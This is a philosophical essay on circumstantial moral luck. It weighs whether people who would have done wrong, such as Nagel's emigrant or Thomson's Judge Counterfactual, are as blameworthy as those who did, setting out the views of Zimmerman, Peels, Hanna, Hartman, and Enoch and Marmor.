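# Circumstantial Moral Luck and Judging People by What They Would Have Done

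## The collaborator and the emigrant: the problem of luck in circumstances

Philosophers speak of moral luck when we judge a person morally for something that depended largely on factors outside that person's control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced the phrase in the 1970s in two papers, both titled "Moral Luck". Williams later recalled that he had expected it to suggest an oxymoron, a remark Dana Nelkin quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004). Circumstantial luck, one variety, is luck in the situations, temptations and opportunities a person meets. Philosophers disagree about whether people who would have done great wrong in other circumstances, but never had the occasion, are as blameworthy as people who had the occasion and did the wrong.

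The literature often returns to a pair of men in Nagel's *Moral Luck*. One is an officer in a concentration camp who might have lived quietly and harmed nobody if the Nazis had never come to power. The other did live quietly, in Argentina, but might have become a camp officer if he had not left Germany "for business reasons in 1930".

Retellings of Nagel's case have changed its details. In Nelkin's entry the men are Nazi collaborators, the year is 1929, and their companies transfer them to Argentina. Hanna (2012), in *Moral Luck Defended*, has a woman who emigrates on business and who "would have collaborated". Two of these changes matter. First, Nagel's emigrant chose to go, and what he did not control was the political catastrophe he avoided by going. An emigrant transferred by his company does not control his departure either. Second, Nagel wrote "might" where Hanna has "would", and what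 someone might have done is true of a great many people and hardly counts against any of them. The puzzle arises only if the emigrant *would* have served, and Nagel himself shifts to that word a few pages later, so the stronger reading is the better one to use.

Some German emigrants must have been people who would have taken part in Nazi crimes had they stayed. Shahvisi, in *Moral Luck*, notes that more than half a million Germans moved to the United States in the two decades before the Third Reich, largely for economic reasons, and infers that some of them were potential Görings and Eichmanns. The inference rests on numbers, because someone who never had the chance to act as Göring did leaves no record of what he would have done.

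Nagel says we ordinarily judge most citizens of Nazi Germany culpable because they had an opportunity to oppose the regime and failed the test. Citizens of other countries never faced that test. Even if some of them would have behaved just as badly, "they simply did not and therefore are not similarly culpable". In a footnote he quotes Thomas Gray's elegy, which imagines that the obscure dead of a country churchyard may include "Some Cromwell, guiltless of his country's blood". This kind of luck can also deprive people of credit, since a person who would have been brave in danger may never meet any.

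### The Control Principle

This verdict conflicts with an idea that seems just as obvious, which Nelkin calls the Control Principle. Under this principle, we may morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. If a woman treads on your toes and you then learn that somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her. Under the comparative version, we ought not to assess two people differently if they differ only in factors beyond their control. If two drivers follow every rule of the road and a dog runs in front of one of them and dies, nobody thinks that driver is the worse person.

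"Luck" in this debate means lack of control. Enoch and Marmor point out in *The Case Against Moral Luck* that it has nothing to do with improbability, so even a very likely event is luck for someone who had no control over it.

Set out in steps, the conflict runs as follows.

1. The officer deserves far more blame than the emigrant.
2. The two men differ in this respect only because of things that neither controlled: the Nazis came to power, and one man happened by then to be out of their reach.
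3. We ought not to assess two people differently if they differ only in factors beyond their control.
4. So the officer does not deserve more blame than the emigrant.

Lines 1 and 4 cannot both be true. Line 3 is hard to give up largely because of a sense of fairness. In *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility*, Hartman quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman to the effect that it is unfair to blame the collaborator more than the non-collaborator when only something outside their control distinguishes them.

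The officer had control over giving orders and carrying them out, but Line 2 is still less secure than it looks. Enoch (2008), in *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice*, illustrates the difficulty with two judges. Charlie regularly takes bribes, while Dana retires without ever having had the chance but would have taken one. Charlie controlled whether he took a bribe, but neither judge controlled whether one was offered, and every later difference between them follows from that. Enoch therefore restates the position of an opponent of moral luck as the claim that two people differ in blameworthiness only if no true description of the case makes the relevant difference between them a matter of luck. "One of them lived under the Nazis and the other did not" is a true description that makes the difference a matter of luck, so on this view the officer and the emigrant are equally blameworthy.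 But if earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, then some true description makes every difference between people a matter of luck, and nobody is more blameworthy than anybody else. Enoch admits this in a footnote, and suggests that those who think free will is compatible with determinism should count only descriptions at a sufficiently high level.

Philosophers are still making new arguments about the difference between controlling an act and controlling whether one is ever in a position to do it. Carlson and colleagues (2025) described a case in which two people both lack second-order control (roughly, control over whether they have control) and only one has ordinary, first-order control over the wrongful acts. They concluded that luck makes that person more blameworthy. Huete Rodríguez (2026), in *Moral luck and higher-order control*, replies that the case involves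 inappropriate judging and no moral luck.

Line 4 implies only that the two men are equally blameworthy, not how blameworthy they are. The emigrant might be as guilty as we take the officer to be, or the officer as innocent as we take the emigrant to be. Hanna emphasizes this. If the emigrant is as culpable as we take a camp officer to be, some fact about him must make him so, and the only candidate seems to be what he would have done. Hanna would rather give up the comparative principle. He argues that it does not follow from the Control Principle, which already captures much of what matters about control.

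### Four kinds of luck

Nagel sorts moral luck into roughly four kinds. Luck in results is luck in how an action turns out. A driver who has neglected his brakes will blame himself far more if a child runs into the road than if none does. Luck in circumstances, as in the emigrant's case, is luck in the situations one faces. Luck in constitution concerns the sort of person one is, including one's inclinations, capacities and temperament. We condemn an envious man for his envy even if he congratulates his rivals cordially, though he probably never chose to be envious. Luck in causes concerns how earlier events determine what a person does, which raises the problem of free will.

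Luck in results is the easier case. Suppose two people fire at their victims and a bird flies into the path of one of the bullets. The law punishes the failed attempt less severely, but the obvious way to treat the pair alike is to look at what each was trying to do. Adam Smith thought that all praise and blame must ultimately belong to the intention, though he conceded that our actual feelings follow consequences. Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, described in Nelkin's entry, give him some support. Participants who compared two scenarios that differed only in outcome tended to find both agents equally blameworthy. Participants who saw just one scenario blamed the agent more when the harm was greater, but almost entirely because they also thought that agent had been more negligent. Özbe (2026), in *Moral Luck, Blameworthiness and mens rea*, argues that results can make one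 careless driver more blameworthy than another, but that a miss cannot make a would-be assassin less blameworthy.

None of this helps with the emigrant. The failed murderer at least intended to kill, but the emigrant never planned or tried to collaborate. As Hanna observes, all that remains to judge are the traits that would have made him a collaborator, such as a tendency to defer to authority and weakness in the face of coercion or manipulation, and plenty of people have those. Judging people by their intentions instead of the results of their actions doesn't remove the problem of luck, because circumstances shape which intentions a person forms. We could judge the emigrant by what he would have intended, but that depends on his temperament, which is also a matter of luck. Nagel argues that if we keep excluding whatever depends on luck, almost nothing is left to judge.

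### Thomson's two judges

The officer and the emigrant have another drawback as a test case. Hartman, in *Against the Character Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, points out that different circumstances lead people to act differently, and that those actions then shape their characters. After some years the officer and the emigrant are probably different sorts of men, even if they were alike in 1930. Anyone who blames the officer more may be responding to what he has become, so the case doesn't separate luck in circumstances from differences in character.

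Judith Jarvis Thomson gives a cleaner example in "Morality and Bad Luck" (1989). Judge Actual and Judge Counterfactual are equally corrupt, and either would freely take a bribe. By chance, someone offers one to Actual, who takes it, and nobody ever offers one to Counterfactual. Thomson grants that only Actual is guilty of bribe-taking, but doubts that we feel an indignation toward Actual that would be out of place toward Counterfactual. Thomson thinks it would be rank injustice for God to send Actual to "a deeper circle of hell."

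Not everyone reacts this way. Hartman, in *Accepting Moral Luck*, thinks we do blame the bribe-taker more, because we believe he deserves more blame, but that we are also drawn to the thought that the two judges must be equal. Our ordinary ideas therefore contradict each other. Hartman concedes that neither reaction can settle the matter by itself, since this contradiction is the problem to be solved.

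The judges share a disposition, which is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain trigger. A glass has a tendency to break when struck, even if it sits untouched in a cupboard for a century. Judge Counterfactual's corruption is a disposition whose trigger never comes. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, for instance that this judge would have taken a bribe if somebody had offered one.

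A person's dispositions and the counterfactuals about what they would have done usually go together, but they are different things. A disposition is something a person has now, whereas a counterfactual describes events that never took place, and it may be true for reasons that have little to do with settled character. For example, a person might freely act quite out of character in sufficiently strange circumstances.

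Counterfactuals also depend on what one changes and what one leaves alone. Shahvisi is an outspoken leftist with a Kurdish father, and is sure that such a person would not have been a Nazi in 1930s Germany, because the Nazis would not have wanted them. Shahvisi then imagines being a blonde German centrist living in Leipzig, and is much less sure of the answer, or even that this person would still be Arianne Shahvisi. The intended change for the emigrant is small, because the man and his country stay as they were in 1930 and only the business trip is cancelled.

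The kind of judgment in dispute also matters. We can judge acts. Taking a bribe is wrong, and only Actual took one. We can judge character, and Thomson's example makes the two judges equally corrupt. Or we can ask how much blame each judge deserves, and people disagree about this. A bad character does not settle the question, because someone might have become bad through no fault of their own. The fact that one story ends worse than the other does not settle it either. Enoch and Marmor compare two earthquakes, one much worse because it killed many more people, though no one is to blame for either.

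Enoch and Marmor also distinguish whether a person is blameworthy from how others may treat him. Nobody could justly punish Judge Counterfactual without some reason to think him corrupt, and an untempted judge gives others little reason to think so. This limit on what others know leaves open what he deserves.

There are four main views. On the counterfactual view, a person can be as culpable for the fact that they would freely have done wrong as someone else is for doing it, so the emigrant may be as guilty as the officer. On the actual-conduct view, blame depends wholly or mainly on what a person did, tried or intended, so the emigrant's quiet life gives us no grounds to blame him as we blame the officer. On the character view, moral judgment should be based on the traits a person actually has, and conduct is evidence of those traits. The two judges therefore deserve the same assessment,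 and the emigrant's case depends on what sort of man he was in Argentina. On the sceptical view, luck undermines moral responsibility altogether, so not even the officer deserves blame.

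## The view that both are equally culpable

Michael Zimmerman gives the fullest defence of the counterfactual view in "Taking Luck Seriously" (2002). He starts from the claim that "luck is irrelevant to moral responsibility" (quoted in Hartman), and he accepts consequences of it that would lead most philosophers to abandon it.

Zimmerman's main example is two assassins, George and Georg, who have the same motives and the same resolve. George shoots and kills Henry, while Georg shoots at Henrik and misses by pure luck. Zimmerman agrees that George is responsible for a death and Georg is not. But he distinguishes the scope of responsibility, which is what a person is responsible for, from its degree, which is how blameworthy or praiseworthy the person is. Henry's death increases the scope of George's responsibility but not its degree.

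In *A Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, Rik Peels doubts that being to blame for one more thing must make a person more to blame overall. Blame may be like interest: a man who is interested in two subjects isn't necessarily more interested than a man who is interested in one.

Now suppose Georg never fires, because a truck blocks his view of Henrik. If an obstacle that stops the bullet doesn't affect how blameworthy he is, it is hard to see why one that arrives a second earlier should. The argument then extends this reasoning to the emigrant.

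1. George freely killed Henry and is to blame for it.
2. Georg would freely have killed Henrik if the truck had not been in the way.
3. Georg had no control over the truck.
4. Factors beyond a person's control make no difference to the degree of that person's responsibility.
5. So Georg is responsible to the same degree as George.
6. The emigrant, likewise, would freely have served in the camp if he had been in the officer's situation. He missed that situation only because he had left Germany on business before the Nazis took power, and he had no control over their rise. So he is responsible to the same degree as the officer.
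7. But the emigrant never did, tried or planned anything of the kind, so there is nothing for which he is responsible.
8. So a person can be responsible to a high degree without being responsible for anything.

Zimmerman describes the emigrant as responsible "tout court". The scope of his responsibility is zero, meaning there is nothing he is responsible for, but its degree is the same as the officer's. As Nelkin explains, he is responsible *in virtue of* the fact that he would freely have done the same wrongs in the same circumstances, and this fact counts against his moral record.

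Step 5 implies that George and Georg are equally culpable, but it leaves open whether both are culpable or neither is. Zimmerman addressed this in an earlier paper, "Luck and Moral Responsibility" (1987). A person has restricted control over an event if he can bring it about or prevent it. He has unrestricted control if he also has restricted control over everything on which the event depends. Nobody has unrestricted control over anything, since nobody controls whether he was born. Zimmerman holds that blame requires only restricted control, which George had over Henry's death. George is therefore still culpable, and by step 5 Georg is equally culpable.

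An opponent can reply that Georg did not have even restricted control over Henrik's death, since the truck made the killing impossible. In the dissertation *Moral Luck* (2012), Patrick Beach makes a related objection to step 8. Someone who controls three events and someone who controls two may have the same degree of control, but someone who controls no events has no degree of control at all. Beach thinks the same is true of responsibility, and that we can already describe what the officer and the emigrant share by saying that both have bad characters. Peels also rejects step 8, arguing that a person who is blameworthy for nothing is not blameworthy.

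In 1987, Zimmerman had considered the alternative of blaming the emigrant *for being such that* he would have collaborated. This gives the blame an object, but an odd one, because being such that one would collaborate is not an action and may not result from any action. Zimmerman worried that such blame would separate responsibility from freedom, so he required that the person would have made the decision freely. If the emigrant would have served only under irresistible compulsion, he is not blameworthy on this view.

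The 1987 paper also limits the claim to people who did not control whether they faced the situation. A judge who never sees a litigant alone because he knows he cannot resist a bribe does control this, so the principle does not apply to him. Hanna bases one of his counterexamples on a man who avoids temptation in this way.

### From circumstances to temperament

The argument also applies to obstacles other than a truck. Suppose that George killed Henry because Henry insulted him, and that Henrik insults Georg, who does nothing. Georg may be too timid to act, too thick-skinned to be upset, or deaf and unable to hear the insults. Zimmerman contends that if Georg would freely have shot Henrik without such a feature, and had no control over having it, he is "just as responsible" as George.

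It is easy to accept that the deaf Georg is as guilty as George, because deafness kept the insult from reaching him much as the truck kept the bullet from reaching Henrik. This is harder to accept about the thick-skinned Georg, who heard the insult but did not want to kill anyone because of it. Calling him as guilty as George means blaming him for what he would have done with a different temperament. His case is very different from that of Thomson's two judges, who were equally corrupt to begin with.

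Hartman describes a timid man who walks away after somebody insults him, but who would freely have attacked the other man if his upbringing had made him irascible. Zimmerman's view also implies that this man is both praiseworthy for walking away and blameworthy in virtue of the assault he would have committed. So the view is not a way of judging character, since it allows that a person may be to blame in virtue of an act that would have been quite out of character.

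Zimmerman could deny that luck like the truck affects blame but allow that luck in temperament does. Hartman, in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, argues that such halfway positions are unstable. If it is unfair for circumstances to affect how much blame a person deserves, it is also unfair for an inherited temper to do so. Hartman draws the opposite conclusion from Zimmerman, but this argument favours Zimmerman's decision to extend his view to temperament over the more cautious version.

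Zimmerman concedes that luck's role "may not be entirely eliminable", because some traits may be essential to a person, so that nobody who lacked them could be that person. If timidity were essential to Georg, a bold man who killed Henrik would not be Georg, and there would be no truth about what Georg would have done without his timidity. Luck would then have spared him blame. Zimmerman denies that timidity and thick skin are essential in this way. Peels, arguing against philosophers who hold that we have our virtues and vices essentially, points out that irascible people sometimes become patient and remain the same people, which is a good reason to agree with Zimmerman.

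### Why we hesitate to blame the emigrant

Anyone who accepts all this has to explain why it seems so wrong. Enoch and Marmor, who also reject moral luck, offer an explanation. In their example, Green and White have separately decided to kill Orange. Green does it first, and White finds out just as he is about to do it himself. If Green tells White "You are just as bad!", Green is right about White's intentions but wrong about his actions. The dispute is over whether White is as blameworthy as Green, and Enoch and Marmor think he is.

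Some defenders of this view suspect that we hesitate to accept it because we are unsure what White would have done. White could answer Green that nobody will ever know, and we rarely have as good evidence about an unperformed act as about a performed one. They also point out that we condemn White more readily than a would-be Nazi collaborator, apparently because White came closer to acting. Neither man did the deed, so closeness should not matter if we judge people only for what they did, but it does matter as evidence if we judge them for what they would have done.

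They acknowledge another explanation, that people who come closer to acting have usually formed more bad intentions and made more preparations, and we blame them for those. They reply that one can construct cases without significant preparations or intentions. But White has already decided to kill a man, so his is not such a case. Someone who thinks blame depends on what people do, try or intend can blame White for that decision and find nothing similar to blame the emigrant for.

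Hartman offers a better test, which removes the uncertainty. Charles enjoys gambling but has never been reckless. If he lost his job, on which most of his self-respect depends, he would go to a casino and freely lose the family's savings. He could easily have lost the job but did not. His wife Jan somehow knows all this and resents him for it. Hartman finds her resentment absurd. To blame someone is to protest against an attitude that their conduct expresses, and Charles has no such attitude, because he thinks that gambling away one's savings is repugnant and has never intended to do it. Since Jan knows what he would have done, doubt about that cannot explain why her resentment seems out of place.

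Enoch and Marmor can appeal to their distinction between whether a person is blameworthy and how others may treat that person. Suppose Debbie risks her life to save a drowning child, and Edward, who is just as brave, never gets the chance. Even if we were sure Edward would have done the same, we would have reasons to celebrate only Debbie, because one purpose of public praise is to hold up an example, which requires a story about what someone did. Similarly, Jan might have no good reason to express resentment to Charles even though he is blameworthy.

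This fits public praise better than it fits Jan. Her resentment is private, she would have suffered from the loss, and she is no hypocrite. Hartman asks how Charles can be blameworthy if even Jan cannot meaningfully blame him. Enoch and Marmor hold that being blameworthy justifies blaming a person, so someone can be blameworthy even when other considerations make it wrong to blame him. But in this case there seems to be no reason for blame that such considerations could outweigh. Uncertainty probably explains much of our reluctance to condemn the emigrant, but Charles's case suggests that it does not explain all of it.

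Enoch and Marmor are less radical than Zimmerman about temperament, and do not ask what people would have done with other characters. They point out that we can judge a character without blaming anyone for it, just as we can admire a painting without considering whether the artist intended its merits. It is bad that Frank is greedy, even if nobody is to blame. But we may blame Frank for not trying to change, because trying is partly up to him. If a friend who is always late has made every reasonable effort to be punctual, we regret the habit but stop condemning it.

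That is a sensible account of how we judge character, and it avoids blaming people for the deeds of imaginary versions of themselves. But it leaves open whether the timid Georg is less culpable than George. Even if Georg is not to blame for his timidity, it is all that separates him from George, and he did not choose it. Enoch and Marmor accept the comparative Control Principle, and Zimmerman's conclusion seems to follow from it more directly than theirs does.

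### Countless unperformed acts

Zimmerman acknowledges that his proposal "opens up the floodgates" for praise as well as blame. Hartman argues that there are infinitely many circumstances a person might have been in, and that in plausibly infinitely many of them the person would freely have done something wrong, so everyone seems to be infinitely blameworthy. If praise and blame do not cancel each other out, as Hartman assumes, everyone is also infinitely praiseworthy for the good deeds they would have done.

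Zimmerman could not easily reply that the extra wrongs add only to the scope of blame and not to its degree. A man who freely commits murder on ten occasions is surely more blameworthy than a man who does it once, and the difference between them need not be due to luck. If further free decisions raise the degree of blame when people make them, the counterfactual view gives no obvious reason why decisions they would have made should not also raise it.

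The result would also weaken a common motive for behaving well. Some people try to do right partly because they want to deserve praise and not blame, but on Zimmerman's view nothing a person actually does can make a significant difference to the total praise or blame they deserve.

Hartman's objection about kind doesn't depend on adding anything up. Mild-mannered Sandra would freely organise the deaths of hundreds of thousands of people in some remote circumstances, so on Zimmerman's view she is as blameworthy as someone who has carried out a genocide. The view also implies that Job, a janitor, deserves as much praise as someone who has cured cancer, because he would have become a chemist and cured it if his life had gone very differently. Neither has done anything that even slightly resembles these deeds.

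Zimmerman can soften this a little by saying that Sandra is only as blameworthy as someone who committed genocide in the circumstances in which she would have done it. Those circumstances might include a dreadful upbringing or other grounds for leniency. But if the counterfactual is true, she would have acted freely, so some of the blame for genocide remains. If temperament can vary too, something similar may be true of nearly everyone, and judgments of blame would then hardly distinguish Sandra from anyone else.

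### Counting only what could easily have happened

Peels thinks that a better account of luck can save the view from these results. He uses a story about a reckless shooting party to show how the problem grows. He and his friend Tom fire at targets in a garden where they know two girls are playing. Fred would have joined them, but his car broke down. Bert would have joined them too if he and Peels had ever met and become friends. The view implies that Fred and Bert are as culpable as Peels and Tom. By the same reasoning, Peels is as guilty as an Aztec priest who sacrificed a peasant, if he would have done the same as a priest in the fifteenth century.

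Peels rejects the usual definition of luck as lack of control, which Zimmerman adopts in *Moral Luck: A Partial Map* (2006). The rotation of Jupiter's upper atmosphere, Peels points out, is beyond his control and is not lucky for anybody. On his account, an event is lucky or unlucky for a person if it meets three conditions:

- the person lacks control over it;
- it matters to the person;
- it happens in the actual world but not in a wide class of nearby possible worlds.

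A possible world is a complete way that things might have been, and it is nearby if it closely resembles the way things actually are. A man who finds his car where he parked it is not usually lucky, because in most nearby worlds nobody steals it. He is lucky if ten thieves set out to steal it that day and all fell ill or missed their trains.

Peels argues that only luck in this sense must not affect the degree of blame. Heinrich betrays a Jew whose hiding place he happens to know. His brother Karl would do the same but does not know of a hiding place. Karl could easily have known of one, so the brothers are equally blameworthy. Alex lives in Australia sixty years later, and would have betrayed a Jew if he had lived in the wartime Netherlands with a different character. That possibility is remote, so Alex is less blameworthy than the brothers, if he is blameworthy at all. Peels also says that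 Karl is blameworthy *for being such that* he would betray someone, which avoids Zimmerman's idea that a person can be blameworthy without being blameworthy for anything.

The repair handles the cases of the Aztec priest and of Sandra as Hartman first describes her, but it does less to limit how much blame people would bear. Hartman grants that there may not be infinitely many circumstances a person could easily have been in, but there are still extremely many, and blame for what the person would have done in them would vastly exceed blame for anything they have done. Peels's version escapes the objection about motivation, since what people actually do shapes their characters, and their characters help determine what they would do. Hartman replies that this gives some acts far too much weight. A single lie that helped form a dishonest character could make the liar blameworthy in virtue of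 an enormous number of further lies he never told.

The objection about kind also applies to the case of Ben, who is neither very good nor very bad. His parents happen to miss a flight that they catch in most nearby worlds, and the plane crashes because of maintenance errors that nothing was likely to prevent. If they had boarded, Ben would have maliciously wanted to punish those responsible and would have freely killed several airline employees. The world in which he kills is close, since only the missed flight prevents the murders. Peels's account therefore makes the actual Ben blameworthy for being such that he would commit murder, although he has never done anything like it.

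A defender of Peels might say that by the time the murders would have happened, the two versions of Ben have grown so different that the world in which he is a murderer is no longer close. Hartman answers that the two histories match exactly until Ben's parents fail to board, so Ben could easily have had to face the choice. The dispute also matters for the emigrant. The world in which he becomes a camp officer may be close if we measure from 1930, when he might easily have stayed in Germany, but very distant if we measure from 1943, after he has spent years in Argentina. Peels's account gives a clear answer for Karl, who lives in the same country as his brother at the same time, but not for Nagel's original pair.

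Ben's grief would mitigate his crime, so the actual Ben would be only as blameworthy as a grieving killer. That result is still odd, though less so. The repair also doesn't resolve the case of Charles and Jan, because Hartman places Charles's dismissal in a close possible world.

Peels's repair weakens the principle that motivated the counterfactual view. He imagines Jenny, who was born in a peaceful democracy but would have committed cruel racist acts if she had been born in Nazi Germany. Her birthplace is beyond her control, but on his account it is not luck, because a world in which she grows up under the Nazis is so far from the actual one. He argues that Heinrich controls his own racist acts, whereas Jenny has no control over what she would be like after a Nazi upbringing. He says that if a time machine could send her there with her present character, she would have that control, because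 she could become a kinder person now, and so she might be as blameworthy as Heinrich.

The reply respects the Control Principle, since Peels blames neither of them for something beyond their control. But without the time machine, Jenny and Heinrich deserve different amounts of blame because of where they were born, which the comparative Control Principle rules out. If factors beyond their control can justify blaming Jenny and Heinrich differently, Peels needs a reason other than control for saying that such factors cannot justify blaming Heinrich and Karl differently. His reason is that Karl could easily have known where someone was hiding.

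## The view that people are blameworthy only for what they did

A philosopher who gives up the comparative Control Principle can simply say that, of the two brothers, only Heinrich is to blame for a betrayal, because only he betrayed a Jew in hiding. On this actual-conduct view, Karl may still be to blame for a good deal, for instance if he went looking for hiding places or resolved to report the first one he found.

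Defenders of this view do not have to give Karl credit for his luck. Zimmerman remarks that a man like Georg, whose shot a truck blocked, should not "pat himself on the back" for avoiding a murder, and Hanna agrees. Hanna claims only that nothing Georg did makes him as culpable as a murderer. Georg is still to blame for his plans and preparations. Hanna suspects that much of our unease about excusing Georg comes from the fact that he was trying to commit murder, whereas the emigrant was never trying to collaborate.

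### Jimmy and Jenny

Hanna offers two counterexamples to the principle that someone who would freely do something in certain circumstances is exactly as responsible as if they had done it. In one, Jimmy has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he makes sure he never does, and he keeps his promise.

The principle implies that Jimmy is as culpable as a man who broke the promise. Hanna thinks he is not culpable at all for what he would have done. People often plan around their weaknesses, and we take this into account when we judge them. Even if Jimmy's weakness counts slightly against him, the fact that he would give in at the restaurant does not make him more culpable.

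Zimmerman's 1987 paper suggests a way out, because it states the principle only for circumstances that a person does not control. Jimmy controls his route, so the restricted principle does not apply to him. But suppose the restaurant closes down. Whether Jimmy drives past it while it is open is now out of his control, and it is still true that he would give in if he did. The restricted principle therefore implies that he becomes as culpable as a promise-breaker on the day the restaurant closes. This is absurd, and it makes his culpability depend on luck, which the principle was meant to prevent.

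The restriction causes another problem. Imagine a second man exactly like Jimmy, except that roadworks force him past the open restaurant and he breaks his promise. Only luck separates the two men, so the comparative Control Principle requires us to blame them equally. The restricted principle cannot explain why, since it doesn't cover the man who could choose his route. We can imagine such an unlucky double for anyone who avoids temptation. A philosopher who wants to keep luck in circumstances from affecting blame therefore has to drop the restriction and must again treat Jimmy as a promise-breaker.

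A defender of the counterfactual view might answer that we should consider both that Jimmy would keep his promise if he could avoid the restaurant and that he would break it if he could not. Together, these facts might make him only as culpable as someone who breaks a promise without premeditation. Hanna replies with a case about praise. Suppose Jimmy is a racist who would spontaneously help anybody he saw suffering, whatever their race. He despises this kindness as a weakness, and stays away from people of other races so that he will never help them. If people deserve credit for what they would do, Jimmy deserves some praise for help he has deliberately avoided giving. Hanna thinks he deserves none. An opponent could still accept that Jimmy deserves some praise, and add that he deserves a great deal of blame for his racism. That is consistent, but it means accepting a very implausible conclusion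 to keep the principle.

Hanna's other character, Jenny (not the Jenny in Peels's example), grew up in a stable, isolated utopia. She never developed the traits that would dispose her to resist tyranny, and under conditions like those of Nazi Germany she would collaborate. Hanna judges her less culpable than someone who actually collaborated. Nelkin points out that Zimmerman seems to have the opposite reaction, so the example alone will not persuade everyone.

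Hanna therefore supports his verdict with an argument about reasons. Someone who is culpable for an act failed to respond well enough to strong reasons against it, so people who are culpable for what they would do must be failing in some similar way. The failure might be that they would not respond to their reasons in other circumstances, but Jimmy foresees that and arranges his life to prevent it, so he is responding to his reasons rather well. Or they might be failing already, because they have reason not to be the sort of person who would act that way. This might be true of Jimmy, who could easily end up outside the restaurant through forgetfulness or bad luck. It is hardly true of Jenny, because nobody has reason to worry about how they would behave in every conceivable situation, and tyranny is a very remote prospect in her world.

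The argument works better for Jenny than for the emigrant. A German in 1930 had far more reason than Jenny to ask himself how he would behave if the Nazis took power. If he never asked, he may be to blame for that, though it is a much smaller fault than running a camp. Jenny's case is also less of a problem for Peels than for Zimmerman, because Peels counts only what could easily have happened.

### Control over acts and control over opportunities

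If the counterfactual view is wrong, the comparative Control Principle is hard to defend, since the view is largely an attempt to save it. Hanna argues that we can give up the comparative principle and keep the ordinary one. The ordinary principle states only a necessary condition for moral assessment, and both assassins meet it. George's killing of Henry depended on factors under his control, and so did Georg's plans to kill Henrik. We can assess each man for what he did, and the principle does not require the two assessments to be equal.

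An opponent will object that only luck explains why we have a killing to assess in one case and merely a plan in the other. Hanna accepts this, but replies that the Control Principle has no bearing on it. People who can't control their circumstances don't control which options they have, but they still control which of those options they take, and we can hold them responsible for that.

Hanna seems right about the logic. A teacher who marks pupils only on their own answers respects the Control Principle even if chance decides which questions each pupil gets. But the pupils who got the hard questions would complain that the exam was unfair, and a similar complaint is the main argument for the comparative principle.

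### Whether unequal blame is unfair

Hanna considers several versions of the complaint, including that it is unfair to judge the officer and the emigrant differently. It would be unfair if it meant applying different standards to them or relying on something irrelevant. But a person who judges both men by what they freely did applies a single standard. Hartman makes the same point about Thomson's two judges, and adds that nobody can simply assert that luck is irrelevant here, since the two sides disagree about that.

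Another version compares the emigrant's lower culpability to an undeserved benefit, as when one of two equally deserving people is better off. Hanna doubts that culpability can be distributed fairly or unfairly. People hand out blame and punishment, not blameworthiness, and how culpable someone is helps determine which treatment would be fair.

A third version is that some people get morally significant opportunities and others don't. Zimmerman once even called the world unjust because an object without free will never has the chance to earn praise or blame. Hanna thinks it isn't unfair that you happen to pass a drowning baby and I never do, because fairness does not require that everyone have equal chances to become a hero or a disgrace. He also adapts a point from the political philosopher Robert Nozick, that treatment can be fair even if the factors behind it are not fair "all the way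 down".

Pupils can object to the exam because a teacher sets the questions and could have set everyone the same ones, but nobody sets the circumstances in which people live. Thomson's remark about God sending Judge Actual to a deeper circle of hell may be so effective because God could have put both judges in the same circumstances.

Zimmerman returned to the matter in "Moral Luck Reexamined" (2015), with an example of two snipers, Bill and Ben, in which luck results in only one of them killing his target. In a passage Hartman quotes in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, he wrote that there may be "a (perhaps metaphorical) sense in which it would be unfair" for Bill to be more culpable than Ben. Metaphorical unfairness does not require anyone to have distributed culpability badly, so it avoids some of Hanna's criticisms, but it also gives the comparative principle less support.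 Enoch has suggested that talk of fairness here may just be a colourful way of expressing the intuition that luck cannot affect blame. If so, the principle rests on that intuition alone.

Hartman adds that Zimmerman already accepts some of this unfairness by conceding that luck in a person's essential traits may affect how much blame they deserve. People have no more control over those traits than over the rise of the Nazis. Zimmerman can explain why correcting for this luck is impossible, but Hartman argues that the impossibility does not make the luck any fairer.

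Other philosophers accept that luck in circumstances affects blame but argue that people still have equal opportunities. Roger Crisp suggests that a harder choice brings more praise for getting it right and less blame for getting it wrong, so the man who stayed in Germany had greater moral opportunities to balance his greater danger. Philip Swenson gives a more precise version of this argument, which Nelkin describes. Alice sees a drowning child while out walking and has a 90% chance of rescuing the child. She will deserve 10 units of praise if she does and 90 units of blame if she does not. Her expected desert, the average of the two results weighted by probability, is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. Claire, who takes a similar walk and meets nobody, also has an expected desert of zero. Neither woman starts with an advantage, and any difference in what they end up deserving comes from Alice's own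 choice.

The proposal is harder to accept for people who were very likely to do wrong. If the officer had a 99% chance of serving, the sum comes to zero only if refusing would have earned him 99 times as much praise as serving earned him blame. If he was certain to serve, it comes to zero only if he deserves no blame for serving. Nelkin raises a different problem, that someone may be blameworthy for failing to act without having exercised any agency at all. The difference between that person and Claire is then the opportunity itself. Hartman doubts that praise and blame come in fine enough amounts for the sums to balance, and observes that people still do not choose how much moral risk they face.

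Hartman also thinks that if fairness allows luck in circumstances to affect blame, it allows luck in results to do so too. Most philosophers accept the first kind of luck but reject the second. Hartman proposes two conditions that make the first kind acceptable. A person is to blame for an event only if it depended on their free act or omission, and only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid it. A woman who drives home drunk meets both conditions for drunk driving. A woman who would have done the same, but whose employer called her in to work that night, does not. Yet a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian also meets both conditions for the death, because it was a foreseeable result of a choice she could have avoided. So anyone who wants to blame people for what they did, but not for how it turned out, needs a reason other than fairness. One possible reason, close to Adam Smith's view, is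 that people are to blame for what they will. This distinguishes the two women without making the driver who killed someone more blameworthy than one who got home safely.

### What Jan could object to

Hartman uses the case of Charles, the gambler who never lost his job, and his wife Jan to support the actual-conduct view more directly, with an argument about the purpose of blame. Hartman takes the idea that blame is a protest from the philosopher Angela Smith. If Paul gossips about Jennifer, her resentment challenges the assumption implicit in his conduct that it is acceptable to treat her this way. It also gives him a chance to see himself through her eyes and feel remorse.

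Charles has given Jan no such assumption to challenge. Hartman also stipulates that the gambling would be out of character for Charles, so Jan cannot protest his present character instead. Hartman concludes that Charles is not blameworthy.

One could object that nobody could know what Jan knows. Hartman answers that we know some facts of this kind about ourselves and those close to us, and rely on them when we make plans. Nothing obviously rules out Jan learning such facts from God or an angel.

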